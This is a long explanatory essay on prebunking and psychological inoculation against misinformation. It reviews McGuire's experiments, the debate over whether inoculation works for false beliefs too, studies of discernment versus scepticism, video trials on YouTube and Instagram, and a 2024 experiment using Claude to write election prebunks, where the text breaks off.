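# Prebunking with language models, against false claims and against true ones

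## How prebunking works, and whether it depends on truth

Prebunking means refuting a claim, or warning people about it, before they meet it. An election office that expects a rumour about postal votes, for example, might explain in advance how those votes are counted. Fact-checking comes after people have seen the claim, and *A Practical Guide to Prebunking Misinformation* (Harjani, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual reasons for not relying on it alone. Checks take time and money, few of the people who saw the falsehood read the correction, and many who do still rely on the false claim.

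Most prebunking uses a method that psychologists call inoculation. The writer warns people that a persuasive message is coming and refutes a weak form of it so they can resist the strong form later, much as a vaccine prepares the body for a virus. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can now write prebunking messages in seconds for almost any position. Whether this is welcome depends partly on whether inoculation protects only true beliefs or protects false ones just as well.

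William McGuire, a social psychologist then at the University of Illinois, developed the theory behind prebunking around 1960, when Americans worried about communist brainwashing. His 1970 article in *Psychology Today* was headlined "A Vaccine for Brainwash," according to a Boston Review essay.

### McGuire's experiments

McGuire started from the idea that people avoid arguments against what they believe. He compared them to someone raised in a germ-free room, who seems healthy but has no defences. To test this, he wanted what he called cultural truisms, beliefs so widely shared that hardly anyone had heard them attacked. In *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (1961), he used four: that everyone should brush their teeth after every meal if at all possible, that everyone should see a doctor at least once a year, that everyone should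 have a yearly chest X-ray to catch tuberculosis, and that penicillin has been, almost without exception, of great benefit to mankind.

The 168 students thought they were taking a test of analytic thinking. They had five minutes to read each message of about 600 words and underline the crucial clause in every paragraph. One kind of message, the refutational defence, opened with a statement that the belief was obviously true but occasionally came under misguided attack. It then listed two counterarguments (for instance, that yearly check-ups would swamp medical facilities) and refuted each in a paragraph. Another kind, the supportive defence, gave two reasons for the belief and mentioned no objections.

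The students then read the attack message, a persuasive text used to test their resistance. It said that modern research was beginning to cast doubt on the belief and presented two counterarguments at full strength. Some students had already seen those two counterarguments refuted, while others had not seen them before. At the end, everyone rated their agreement with each truism on a 15-point scale.

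| What students read | Mean belief (out of 15) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.44 |
| Attack only | 9.94 |
| Reasons in favour, then attack | 10.54 |
| Refutation, then attack with the same arguments | 12.16 |
| Refutation, then attack with new arguments | 9.96 |
| Refutation and reasons in favour, then attack with new arguments | 11.19 to 11.30, depending on order |

The attack alone lowered belief by 2.5 points. A refutation prevented nearly all of that drop when it had addressed the attack's arguments, but none of it when the arguments were new. Among students who saw no attack, reasons in favour raised belief to 13.48, the highest score in the experiment, yet such reasons gave little protection against an attack. Students who read only a refutation scored 11.30, somewhat below those who had read nothing, though the difference was not significant. A message can evidently build resistance without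 strengthening belief.

McGuire attributed the failure against new arguments to timing. In this experiment, the attack followed the refutation within minutes. In two related experiments, he left a gap of two days or a week, and the refutation also helped against arguments it had not mentioned. He supposed that people need time to work out a defence of something they have never had to defend. *Inoculation theory in the post-truth era* (Compton, van der Linden and colleagues, 2021) reports that decades of later work have found this wider protection, which researchers call an "umbrella".

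Later research supports the basic effect. Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023), in *Sixty Years Later*, repeated the first experiment in the series, by McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis, on 679 Dutch students, with two to seven days between the prebunk and the attack. Belief fell by 1.40 points among students who had read an inoculation message, by 2.40 among those who had read supportive arguments and by 2.22 among those who had read nothing. Compared with reading nothing, inoculation reduced the loss of belief by a little over a third. The effect was not consistent across topics. For a truism about antibiotics, the difference between inoculated students and those who had read nothing was not statistically significant. Meta-analyses, which pool many such experiments, also find a positive effect on average.

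### From warning to resistance

For example, a message defending the truism that people should brush their teeth twice a day might open with a forewarning that readers are right to brush but may soon see an article urging them to stop. It would then give a weakened counterargument in a sentence or two, such as that brushing grinds away enamel and that our ancestors managed without toothbrushes. A longer refutation would follow. Gentle brushing with a soft brush removes very little enamel, the acid from plaque bacteria destroys much more, and archaeologists find plenty of rotten teeth in ancient jaws. A week later, the reader would see the attack message, a confident page on the dangers of brushing that cites figures and professors.

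Psychologists explain the reader's resistance by a sequence that begins with threat, the realisation that a belief one took for granted is open to attack. *Threat and/in Inoculation Theory* (Compton, 2021) reviews the evidence. The forewarning and the counterargument each produce threat, but when a message contains both, most of the threat comes from the forewarning. A message can work without an explicit warning because seeing a counterargument is unsettling enough. More threat does not seem to produce more resistance, so threat may only need to reach a threshold. Threat also differs somewhat from fear, because measures of how motivated people feel to defend their view fit the theory better than measures of how apprehensive they are.

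Threat motivates the reader, who starts to care about a subject she had never thought about, looks for arguments, and often talks it over with other people. This helps explain McGuire's odd finding that reasons in favour did little for students who saw no need for them, but more for students whom a refutation had already shaken.

The last step is practice in counterarguing. A counterargument followed by its refutation shows the reader how to answer an objection and gives her material for the answer. An objection too strong for its refutation would persuade her instead of preparing her. According to Compton and colleagues, however, resistance does not depend on recalling specific points from the message, which suggests that motive and habit account for much of the resistance.

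McGuire doubted that all of this would carry over to controversial subjects, where people already know that others disagree with them. Sander van der Linden, a Cambridge psychologist, came to think that inoculation could work on more subjects than McGuire expected, according to a Pulitzer Center profile. Van der Linden and his co-workers tried it on climate change with 2,167 Americans. The attack message was a petition in which 31,000 supposed scientists denied that humans are warming the planet. One prebunk was a brief warning. A fuller one warned of politically motivated groups and pointed out that the signatories included the Spice Girls. Both protected people's estimates of how far climate scientists agree, but the fuller one did so more strongly.

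### Claims and techniques

The prebunk about the petition was claim-based, meaning that it refuted one specific claim. Practitioners often call this approach "issue-based", and Harjani and colleagues advise aiming at the broader narrative behind a group of claims. The drawback of claim-based prebunking is that somebody has to foresee the claim and write the refutation, and nobody can do that for every falsehood in circulation.

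A technique-based prebunk teaches people to recognise a method of manipulation whatever the subject. John Cook, a climate communication researcher, showed people how the tobacco industry had used fake experts, and they then spotted the same trick in messages about the climate. One well-known video explains the false dichotomy, which presents only two options when there are more, with a line from *Star Wars* in which Anakin Skywalker tells Obi-Wan Kenobi that anyone not with him is his enemy. More recently, *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, 2026) used Instagram to test a 19-second clip about emotional manipulation. The Commons Library's *A Guide to Prebunking* advises targeting a claim when a particular danger is near, such as a false election date just before the vote, and a tactic when the aim is general resilience.

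Either kind of prebunk can be passive or active. In a passive prebunk, people read or watch the refutation. In an active one, they produce something themselves. Some of McGuire's students wrote their own defences, and players of the online game *Bad News* build a fake-news business and learn its methods by using them. Harjani and colleagues expect longer and more involving formats to have larger and longer-lasting effects, but Compton's review treats the advantage of active over passive inoculation as unproven.

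Technique-based prebunks differ considerably from McGuire's original messages. Fransen and colleagues point out that his messages always concerned the belief they were meant to protect, and gave people reasons to think harder about it. A lesson on manipulation instead teaches people how to recognise suspect texts, but a reader may recognise a text as manipulative and still be influenced by it.

### The case that truth plays no part

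None of the steps from threat to counterarguing depends on whether the belief is true. People feel threatened when someone attacks a belief they hold, even if it is false, and a refutation gives them practice if it sounds convincing. For example, many people wrongly believe that a goldfish forgets everything within seconds. A writer could warn them that they will soon hear that goldfish remember things for months, present a weak version of the evidence, and dismiss it as wishful thinking by fond owners. That message would have every part of the tooth-brushing one.

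McGuire's own materials lend the argument some support. After the session he told his students that the messages had been written "strictly for propaganda purposes, without any necessary regard for the evidence", and Fransen and colleagues told theirs that the texts were "not based on the truth". The prebunks still worked. One of McGuire's truisms was that everybody should have a yearly chest X-ray, which few doctors would now recommend. This evidence shows that doubtful facts can inoculate people, but not that a false belief, once inoculated, withstands an accurate attack, because the attack messages were no more tied to the evidence than the defences.

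Later experiments tested inoculation on positions that can hardly be called true or false. Compton and colleagues describe one that strengthened support for medical experiments on animals against a film condemning them, and another that defended agricultural biotechnology against activists' arguments. Throughout their review they write of protecting "desirable" positions, and whoever designs the message decides what is desirable. Compton also notes that when an inoculation message reaches people who already hold the opposite view, the counterarguments reassure them and the refutations threaten them, so the effect of each part depends on what the reader already believed.

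Zhou and Shen (2025), in *Persistence of Misinformation*, treat a correction as just another message that contradicts what a person believes. If that person believes a falsehood, the accurate correction is the attack message, and it should be possible in principle to inoculate them against it. Zhou and Shen, however, propose inoculation as a remedy for misinformation.

Philosophers have raised the same worry. Endre Begby (2021), in *Evidential Preemption*, examines speakers who make a claim and add that others will soon present evidence against it. The hearer learns to expect that evidence and to regard it as misleading, or as something the speaker has already taken into account, so it no longer gives her much reason to change her mind when it arrives. Begby thinks this can inoculate an audience against contrary evidence and so enable manipulation. On his account, even a reasonable hearer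 can be affected, because if she has reason to trust the speaker, the warning gives her some reason to discount people who later present contrary evidence. A critical reply, *Against Evidential Preemption* (2026), grants that people often use the strategy in public debate.

C. Thi Nguyen, in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, describes echo chambers in similar terms, as groups that shut out other voices by manipulating whom their members trust. Hales, in *How to Build an Epistemic Echo Chamber*, accepts the comparison to inoculation but argues that an echo chamber is good if it raises its members' confidence in truths and inoculates them against falsehoods. His defense of some echo chambers concedes that good and bad ones can have the same structure.

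The journalist Denyse O'Leary makes this argument most bluntly in Mind Matters' *The Hot New Word for Propaganda*. She writes that prebunking would work just as well against correct information, and that when all the examples come from one side, the older word for it is propaganda. She offers no experimental evidence, and McGuire's results do not support a claim as strong as "just as well".

### Two replies, and what would test them

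Defenders of prebunking can answer that prebunks against true claims should be harder to write and quicker to fail, because a refutation needs evidence. Someone defending a true belief can cite measurements that survive checking, while someone defending a false one has to invent them or rely on weak points that a good attack message will expose.

This is plausible where readers can check the facts or later come across them, but McGuire's students had only five minutes and no library to consult. People can also sometimes defend a false claim without inventing anything. Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2021), in *Inoculation Theory and Misinformation*, discuss a newspaper headline about a "healthy" doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. The headline contained no factual errors, but it suggested something to millions of readers that the evidence did not support. True claims have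 an advantage when all the evidence is considered, but a short message can include only a few pieces of it.

The other reply is that technique-based prebunks don't take sides on any claim. Roozenbeek and van der Linden argue that these prebunks avoid the question of what counts as fact, and so may seem less biased than a fact-check. The video researchers make a similar point in Context's *Prebunking how to build resilience against online misinformation*. They avoid discussing what is true and which sources are reliable, because that provokes disagreement, and they take their examples from popular culture.

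Teaching people to recognize techniques does reduce the scope for abuse, since a lesson on false dichotomies from *Star Wars* protects no particular doctrine. But honest people use emotional language too, and O'Leary observes that during the pandemic both sides used every technique on the prebunkers' list. She adds that sometimes there really are only two choices. Some techniques cannot be defined without a view of the facts. In the list that Harjani and colleagues give, "false balance" means presenting two positions as equals when one has far more evidence behind it, so a teacher must know which position that is. Whoever picks the examples can also introduce bias, for instance by finding scapegoating only in one party's speeches.

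An experiment could largely settle whether prebunking depends on truth. Researchers would choose pairs of beliefs, one true and one false, that people hold with equal confidence. Equally skilled writers would prebunk the challenge to each belief, and participants would then read a message attacking either the true belief or the false one. If truth doesn't matter, both groups should resist equally. If evidence helps, the prebunks that defend falsehoods should protect less, wear off sooner, or work only where the writers made things up. Studies of metainoculation, which means inoculating people against an inoculation message they are about to receive, come close to this design, as do trials in which the same language model argues for and against a falsehood.

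For technique-based prebunks the essential thing is to show people true items as well as false ones, and to count the mistakes on both.

### Discernment and response bias

Discernment is how well people tell true items from false ones. Response bias is a general tendency to call items true, or to call them false, regardless of whether they are. A prebunk can change either, and we cannot tell which it changed from a drop in belief in false items alone.

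Signal detection theory offers a way to separate them. It assumes that every headline strikes the reader as more or less plausible, that true headlines seem more plausible on average, and that she accepts whatever passes some threshold. Discernment is the distance between the average true headline and the average false one. Response bias is where she sets the threshold. If H is the share of true headlines that people accept and F the share of false ones, then

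d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle: z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A d′ of zero means that people cannot tell true from false at all. The usual measure of response bias is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], which is positive when people lean towards disbelief.

Suppose that before a prebunk people accept 70% of true headlines and 40% of false ones. The table sets this beside two possible results.

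| | True accepted | False accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the prebunk | 70% | 40% | 0.52 − (−0.25) ≈ 0.78 | −0.14 |
| After: more sceptical | 58% | 28% | 0.20 − (−0.58) ≈ 0.78 | 0.19 |
| After: more discerning | 70% | 25% | 0.52 − (−0.67) ≈ 1.20 | 0.08 |

In the sceptical case, belief in both false and true headlines falls by 12 points, and d′ does not change. People have raised their threshold for believing any headline but have not become better at telling true ones from false ones. In the discerning case, belief in false headlines falls by 15 points, belief in true ones does not change, and d′ rises by half. An experimenter who showed participants only false headlines would see falls of 12 and 15 points and could not tell the two cases apart.

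The difference matters more when most of what people read is accurate. If 90 of every 100 headlines are true, the readers in this example judge 69 correctly before the prebunk. Afterwards, the sceptical readers judge about 59 correctly and the discerning readers about 70.

In five experiments summarised by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, inoculation made people better at spotting emotional manipulation. It made them better at telling true content from false only when the researchers had first prompted them to think about accuracy.

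## Prebunking videos tested in surveys and on social media

Inoculation messages are now usually online games, short texts or videos of about a minute. Videos suit large campaigns because a company can run them as advertisements, and Google has shown prebunking videos to hundreds of millions of people. People wrote these videos, so their test results also provide a baseline for prebunks that language models write.

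### YouTube and Instagram

For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) made five videos on emotionally manipulative language, incoherent arguments, false dichotomies, scapegoating, and attacks on a person instead of their argument. Each video follows the usual pattern of a warning, a refutation and a harmless example, such as an incoherent argument from the cartoon *Family Guy*.

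In six randomised experiments with 6,464 people, Roozenbeek and colleagues found that the videos helped viewers name the techniques, tell trustworthy posts from untrustworthy ones, and make better choices about what they said they would share. The team then ran the videos as YouTube advertisements aimed at Americans who watched political news. Within a day, viewers and a randomly chosen group who had not seen the videos took a quiz in which they had to pick out the technique in a post. This field study had 22,632 participants, and van der Linden puts the gain in correct answers at about 5% to 10%. The quiz tested only whether people could recognise a technique, not whether they believed or shared fewer false claims.

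The Instagram trial of the 19-second clip on emotional manipulation produced a much larger gain. In February 2025, van der Linden and his co-workers showed the clip to 375,597 British users aged 18 to 34. The clip used an invented headline, "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer", to warn them about fearmongering. Between one and ten days later, a poll showed users another invented headline and asked whether it used fearmongering or a false dilemma. Of the 403 people who had watched the clip and answered, 60% correctly chose fearmongering. In a comparison group of the same size, 38% did, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. The difference was 21 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 15 to 28.

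Some of that difference may come from who watched. Instagram does not let advertisers assign users at random, so the team used people born in April, July and October as the comparison group, which is a sensible substitute. But in the group shown the clip, the poll went only to users who had watched at least half of it, about 12% of those it reached. The comparison group was not filtered this way. People who watch that much of an advertisement about manipulation may be more attentive than most and might have done better on the poll anyway. Fewer than 1% of the users in either group answered the poll. Van der Linden acknowledges that users selected themselves and that designs of this kind often show a best case.

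The poll also had only one headline, which was manipulative. A viewer who had started to see fearmongering everywhere would have answered correctly, so the poll could not measure discernment. The team did record one behaviour, clicks on a link to learn more about prebunking. Users who had watched the clip clicked the link 0.31% of the times the poll appeared, compared with 0.11% in the other group.

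### Surveys in 12 EU countries

Before the European elections of June 2024, Google, its unit Jigsaw and the non-profit Moonshot ran the largest prebunking campaign so far, reaching more than 120 million YouTube users. The videos dealt with scapegoating, decontextualisation (leaving out context in a way that misleads) and discrediting (attacking a person to undermine what they say). Google's own polls of YouTube viewers showed an average improvement of 1.53%, far below the Instagram result.

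Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*, tested the same videos three months after the vote. They ran 13 surveys (Belgium had one in French and one in Flemish) with 19,735 people aged 45 or over. Participants watched either a 50-second prebunking video or a minute of Lionel Messi's football highlights. In France, Germany and Italy, some people saw 20-second versions.

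Participants then judged a series of short statements and headlines, some manipulative and some neutral on the same topic. One manipulative item was "Local businesses failing because of teens' online shopping addiction!" Its neutral counterpart gave the percentage of Americans with a shopping addiction. For each item, participants rated on seven-point scales how manipulative it was and how willing they would be to share it. They also chose the technique from a list that included "None of the above".

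The table gives the effects of the 50-second videos as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations. The average viewer scores higher than about 54% of the control group when d is 0.1, and higher than about 69% when d is 0.5.

| Effect of the video on | Scapegoating | Decontextualisation | Discrediting |
|---|---|---|---|
| How manipulative the manipulative items seemed | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
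| How manipulative the neutral items seemed | 0.02 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Naming the technique in manipulative items | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Answering "None of the above" for neutral items | −0.20 | −0.19 | −0.13 |
| Willingness to share manipulative items | 0.07 | −0.04 | 0.01 |
| Willingness to share neutral items | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

The videos taught people the names of techniques more than they changed what people thought of the items. An effect of 0.11 on the ratings is about a fifth of a point on the seven-point scale. Even for naming techniques, the effects were smaller than the average of 0.50 in the laboratory experiments behind the YouTube study.

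All six videos, long and short, also made viewers worse at recognising that a neutral item used no technique, though viewers did not rate neutral items as more manipulative. Biddlestone and colleagues offer several explanations. The answer list included decoys that no video had explained, which may have confused people. Short videos full of theory may also lead viewers to apply their new labels too widely. People's answers on the neutral items were not very consistent with one another, so small effects on them could be noise.

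The 50-second videos improved "technique discernment" by between 0.20 and 0.38, but the study's measure of it makes the benefit look larger than it was. Biddlestone and colleagues subtracted the percentage of neutral items a person labelled correctly from the percentage of manipulative items they labelled correctly. Someone who saw the right technique in every item, including the neutral ones, would get the top score of 100, while someone who made no mistakes would get 0. Adding the two percentages would have measured discernment better. Judging by the effect sizes and standard deviations, the 50-second scapegoating video raised correct answers by roughly 14 percentage points on manipulative items and lowered them by roughly 8 on neutral ones, which is still a net gain. For the 20-second version, the two changes nearly cancel out.

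The ratings of manipulativeness don't have this problem. On those ratings, the 50-second videos did improve discernment (d of about 0.1), but among the 20-second videos, only the one on discrediting did.

The surveys recorded only people's intentions, not their behaviour. All the videos widened the gap between people's willingness to share neutral items and manipulative ones, mostly by making viewers more willing to share neutral items. The long scapegoating video also made viewers slightly more willing to share scapegoating items. Biddlestone and colleagues suspect that the videos encouraged sharing in general.

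When each country's survey was analysed separately, the ratings showed better discernment only in Belgium, Germany, Hungary, Italy and Poland. The scapegoating and discrediting videos tended to work better on left-leaning or politically tolerant viewers, whereas Roozenbeek and colleagues had found similar effects across the political spectrum.

Other videos show a similar gap between detecting manipulative content and distinguishing it from neutral content. In *Development and validation of six inoculation videos that prebunk manipulation tactics*, Biddlestone, Roozenbeek and colleagues first tested videos on polarisation, conspiracy theories and fake experts with 1,583 people. All three improved detection, but only the polarisation video helped viewers tell the two kinds of content apart. In a second experiment, a video about "moving the goalposts" seemed to make viewers more distrustful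 of related content in general.

### How long the effects last

Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer* summarises five experiments in which Rakoen Maertens and colleagues followed 11,759 Americans. They tested people straight after an inoculation, and about 10 and 30 days later. The effect of the game *Bad News* was no longer statistically significant after nine days. The effect of a text about the scientific consensus on climate change was weaker and inconclusive by day 30. A video on emotional manipulation had the most lasting effect, which was still clear at 30 days. A 30-second version of the video worked as well as one of nearly two minutes.

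In every format, the effect faded exponentially. People lost the same fraction of the remaining effect in each period, so the losses were steepest in the first few days.

Some participants had a booster session on about the tenth day. Reading the text again or playing a shorter version of the game had no statistically reliable benefit over no booster. For the video, the researchers compared a repeat of the original with two new clips, one that reviewed the manipulation tactics and one that only repeated the warning. At 30 days, people who had seen the clip about tactics still showed the full original effect, while the other two groups kept about 86% of it. As many as 60% of participants had dropped out of one of the experiments by then, so small differences between boosters may not mean much.

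People who remembered more of the original message resisted misinformation better later, and memory predicted resistance better than motivation did. This fits poorly with the view of Compton and colleagues that resistance does not depend on recalling specific points. The disagreement may come from the kind of prebunk. An essay that threatens someone's belief about tooth-brushing can lead them to keep finding arguments to defend that belief long after they have forgotten the essay, but people need to remember what scapegoating is to apply a lesson on it.

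Against this background, the Instagram result is surprisingly durable. Five months after the campaign, 66% of the group who had watched the clip answered correctly, compared with 44% of the comparison group, so the difference had not shrunk. Van der Linden suggests that a single technique is easy to remember, but he also allows that more motivated users may have been likelier to answer the second poll. The team got 244 responses to that poll from viewers of the clip. The respondents were probably not the same people as in the first poll, and in both polls the viewers had chosen to watch.

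In the EU surveys, people who remembered seeing one of the videos during the election campaign were more confident that they could detect manipulation than people seeing the video for the first time, but they seemed worse at detecting it. Biddlestone and colleagues take this as a reason for booster sessions. The evidence is weak, because fewer than 200 people remembered any given video and they may already have differed from the rest.

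### Better judgement or more suspicion

Early reports on inoculation focused on how many false items people caught, which cannot show whether they had become better at telling true from false or only more suspicious. In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2022) tried to find out which by reanalysing five studies of two games, *Bad News* and *Go Viral!* (about COVID-19 misinformation). Participants had typically rated true and fake news items before and after playing, and most of the studies had a control group that played an unrelated game.

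Their method was the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which psychologists adopted from work on wartime radar operators. If people rate the reliability of each item from 1 to 7, the analyst treats each rating in turn as the cut-off for calling an item false. At each cut-off, she plots the share of fake items that fall below it (hits) against the share of true items that do (false alarms). People who only become more suspicious move along the same curve, with more hits and more false alarms, while people who become more discerning move to a higher curve. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen fake one, so 50% means guessing and 100% means telling them apart perfectly.

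Where the true and fake items were comparable, the games did not raise the curve. Players simply called more of everything false.

New data supported the same conclusion. The game *Bad News* had seemed effective in an earlier experiment, but the published report left out the three true tweets that participants had also rated. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* describes four repetitions of that experiment with more true tweets. In all four, the game reduced belief in false and true tweets by the same or nearly the same amount. The paper's ROC analysis found a shift towards disbelief and little or no change in people's ability to tell true tweets from false ones. However, players may have changed how they used the rating scale rather than what they believed.

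The proponents of inoculation answered with a much larger analysis. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) covered 33 experiments with 37,025 participants, using a hierarchical model to estimate both the effect in each experiment and the average across all of them. Both games and videos made people better at telling reliable news from unreliable news, without increasing response bias. In the graph Stafford describes in *Helping people spot misinformation*, the curve for inoculated people lies above the control group's along its whole length.

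Another large analysis, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, pooled individual data from 30 experiments with 30,530 people and reached the opposite conclusion. Inoculation and media literacy training both made people more inclined to call information false, but no better at telling which information was false. Paying people improved their discernment without making them more inclined to disbelieve, which suggests that many participants could have done better had they tried harder.

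Stafford points out that all 33 experiments in Simchon and colleagues' analysis came from their own extended research group. If those experiments share a flaw, such as false items that look obviously false, pooling them does not remove it, however many participants they include. He has no evidence of such a flaw, and the analysis moved him back towards thinking that inoculation works, but he still wants an explanation for the contrary results from other laboratories.

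The choice of test items could explain much of the conflict. In the EU surveys, the line about teenagers ended in an exclamation mark and its counterpart was a dry statistic, so a viewer could tell them apart by tone. In real news, a true headline can be alarming and a false one dull. According to Khimani, in *Lessons learned*, the five experiments on emotional manipulation by researchers at Cornell and MIT used headlines based on true and false content about current events. That may be why inoculation alone did not improve discernment there. The researchers' own explanation is that people on social media often don't think about accuracy at all. Their team overlapped with the one behind the YouTube study, since Beth Goldberg and Stephan Lewandowsky worked on both.

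Designers of inoculation games have started to respond to the criticism. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues added exercises in which players learn whether they judged an item correctly. But according to a recent review, *Inoculation Theory As A Design Approach To Game-Based Misinformation Interventions*, researchers are still divided over whether the games improve discernment or make people sceptical of all news.

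### Belief in accurate claims

Neither the EU study nor the Instagram poll can show whether a prebunking video lowers belief in accurate claims. The EU study had neutral items, which are not the same as accurate claims. One was a photograph of protesters with the headline "Protests over new laws", and participants rated how manipulative it was, not whether they believed it. The Instagram poll had no accurate or neutral items.

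Some meta-analyses also cover only misleading content. *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation*, which combines 40 studies with 85,373 participants, finds that inoculation lowered the credibility of such content by 0.35 standard deviations, but general distrust could have produced the same result. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 42 studies by Lu, Hu and colleagues (2023), finds that inoculation lowered belief in misinformation by 0.36 standard deviations and raised belief in real information by 0.20. That rise is the opposite of what the repetitions of the *Bad News* experiment found. Inoculation did not reliably reduce people's willingness to share misinformation.

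*Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* tested how well people judged true and false statements, some in favour of climate action and some in favour of delaying it. An inoculation that stressed accuracy made people slightly better at spotting false statements in favour of delay, with an effect of 0.11, but no better at spotting false statements in favour of action. It had no meaningful effect on their judgement of true statements on either side.

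Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, used a language model to help catalogue the persuasion strategies in 214,646 fact-checked claims, then turned the results into a written briefing for human readers. The briefing explained which strategies are common and which tend to appear together, and readers practised spotting them. To keep readers from becoming too suspicious, it also reminded them that a persuasive strategy does not make a claim false. 749 Americans received this briefing, one of three shorter alternatives, or none, and each rated 7 true claims and 13 false ones written by AI.

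Belief in the true claims was almost identical in all five groups, at 5.08 to 5.09 out of 7. The full briefing widened the gap between ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points, which was not statistically significant. On topics participants said were unfamiliar, it widened the gap by 0.42 points, which was significant. Only 85% of people finished the longer briefings, compared with 92% for the others, so those who did may have been unusually motivated.

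The reminder may matter more than these averages suggest. Guo and colleagues also gave the briefings to language models that rated claims while role-playing survey respondents. Without the reminder, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash lowered its average rating of true claims from 5.26 to 4.82 and did not lower its rating of false ones. With the reminder, it rated true claims higher and false ones lower. Human readers did not rate true claims lower when the reminder was missing, so the result is more of a concern for AI systems that screen content than for people.

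### What people choose to read

Inoculation might also steer people away from false articles before they read them. Chun, Durbin and colleagues, in *Inoculation discourages consumption of news from unreliable sources*, tested this at Dartmouth College with 3,007 Americans, split about evenly between Democrats and Republicans. Half read a warning about fake experts, based on Cook's tobacco example, with a paragraph each on climate change and genetically modified (GM) food. The others read about Delta Airlines. All then saw four headlines each on climate change and GM food, two with accurate claims from reliable experts and two with false claims from unreliable ones.

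When asked to pick one climate headline to read, 73.4% of the inoculated group chose a reliable one, compared with 63.6% of the control group. For GM food, the figures were 61.3% and 57.3%. Nearly all of the difference came from people avoiding unreliable headlines. The inoculated group said they were less likely to click on each of the four unreliable headlines, by 0.19 to 0.33 points on a four-point scale, and rated them less accurate. They said they were more likely to click on only one of the four reliable headlines, by 0.08 points, and rated none of the four more accurate.

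Participants then read an article containing misinformation, either a version of the climate petition described earlier or a similar one about GM food. The article made their beliefs less accurate whether or not they had read the warning. On the four-point scale, the climate article lowered accuracy by 0.087 points in the control group and 0.054 in the inoculated group. The GM food article lowered it by 0.115 and 0.064. Inoculated people lost less in both cases, but the differences were small enough to be chance. The warning may still have given some protection that was too small to detect with some 3,000 participants. Chun and colleagues doubted that covering two subjects had weakened their message, because the same message clearly changed which headlines people chose.

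The warning also reduced belief in one accurate headline, which reported that 90 Nobel laureates in physics, chemistry and medicine consider GM food safe. Inoculated participants were 0.07 points less likely to want to read it and rated it 0.05 points less accurate. Chun and colleagues suggest that readers took the laureates for another set of fake experts. A Nobel Prize in physics doesn't qualify someone in crop science, so a participant who had learned the lesson properly would have had reason to doubt the headline.

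## Election prebunks written by a language model

During an election campaign, rumours can spread faster than experts can write prebunks against them. Betsy Sinclair, a political scientist at Washington University in St. Louis, explains in Caltech's *Using AI to Thwart Election Misinformation* that AI has made fiction cheaper to produce, while verified information is still expensive. She, Mitchell Linegar, Michael Alvarez and van der Linden tested whether a language model could write the prebunks, in two experiments on registered voters before the US presidential election of November 2024. The first, in August, used short articles, and the second, in the last days of the campaign, mostly used a chatbot.

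### One prompt for five rumours

For the first experiment, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation*, chose five common rumours about American elections:

- Fraudulent votes, for example by non-citizens, were numerous enough to change results.
- Voter rolls contained many ineligible people, whose votes may have counted.
- Hackers altered results through vulnerable voting machines without anyone noticing.
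- Changes in the vote totals after election night were a sign of cheating. The researchers call this rumour "blue shift", because postal votes, which often take longer to count, tend to favour Democrats in some areas.
- Certain voting methods or machines were insecure by design, or served to commit fraud.

The researchers developed their prompt on the voter fraud rumour alone. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic, a news article that endorsed the rumour, a set of official facts and a draft prompt. Then they read Claude's prebunk and rewrote the prompt to fix the faults they found. They repeated this until reviewers with experience of writing prebunks wanted no more changes. For each of the other four rumours, they kept the finished prompt and supplied only the new rumour and a new article.

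The prompt begins with a long description of the project as safe, accurate and non-partisan, followed by instructions to write a warning, a "weakened dose" and a refutation. The weakened dose is an invented news item of two or three sentences, emotional and exaggerated, without real names or places. The refutation should explain the tactics behind such claims, stress how rare fraud is, and show that any real discrepancies are small compared with the total number of votes. The prompt also directs the model to imitate the approved voter fraud article.

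The official facts came from "Rumor vs. Reality", a web page (no longer online) of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the US Department of Homeland Security. The model made the prebunks easy to write, but it still relied on the agency for the verified information, which Sinclair calls expensive.

The prebunk about hacking, which is typical of the results, is claim-based but ends with a short lesson on technique. It opens by warning that politically motivated people often spread false information about elections. It then describes an imaginary whistleblower from a voting machine company who claims to have watched foreign hackers change thousands of votes at the click of a button. The refutation is that officials test and certify the machines, that experts have found no evidence of manipulation affecting any result, and that audits would reveal a change of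 millions of votes. The closing lesson advises readers to be wary of sensational language, anonymous sources and claims of vast conspiracies.

The prompt nowhere asks the model to check whether the rumour is false. The researchers had already settled that when they chose the five.

### What the voters read

The polling company YouGov recruited 4,293 registered voters for the experiment. Each was randomly assigned to one of the five rumours, and to read either the prebunk against it or a placebo first. Everyone then read an attack message, which was an article from the right-wing news site Breitbart, lightly edited to take two or three minutes to read. Before and after reading, participants rated from 0 to 10 how confident they were that the rumour was true, and how confident they were that officials would count ballots across the country accurately. YouGov questioned 3,520 of them again one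 to three weeks later.

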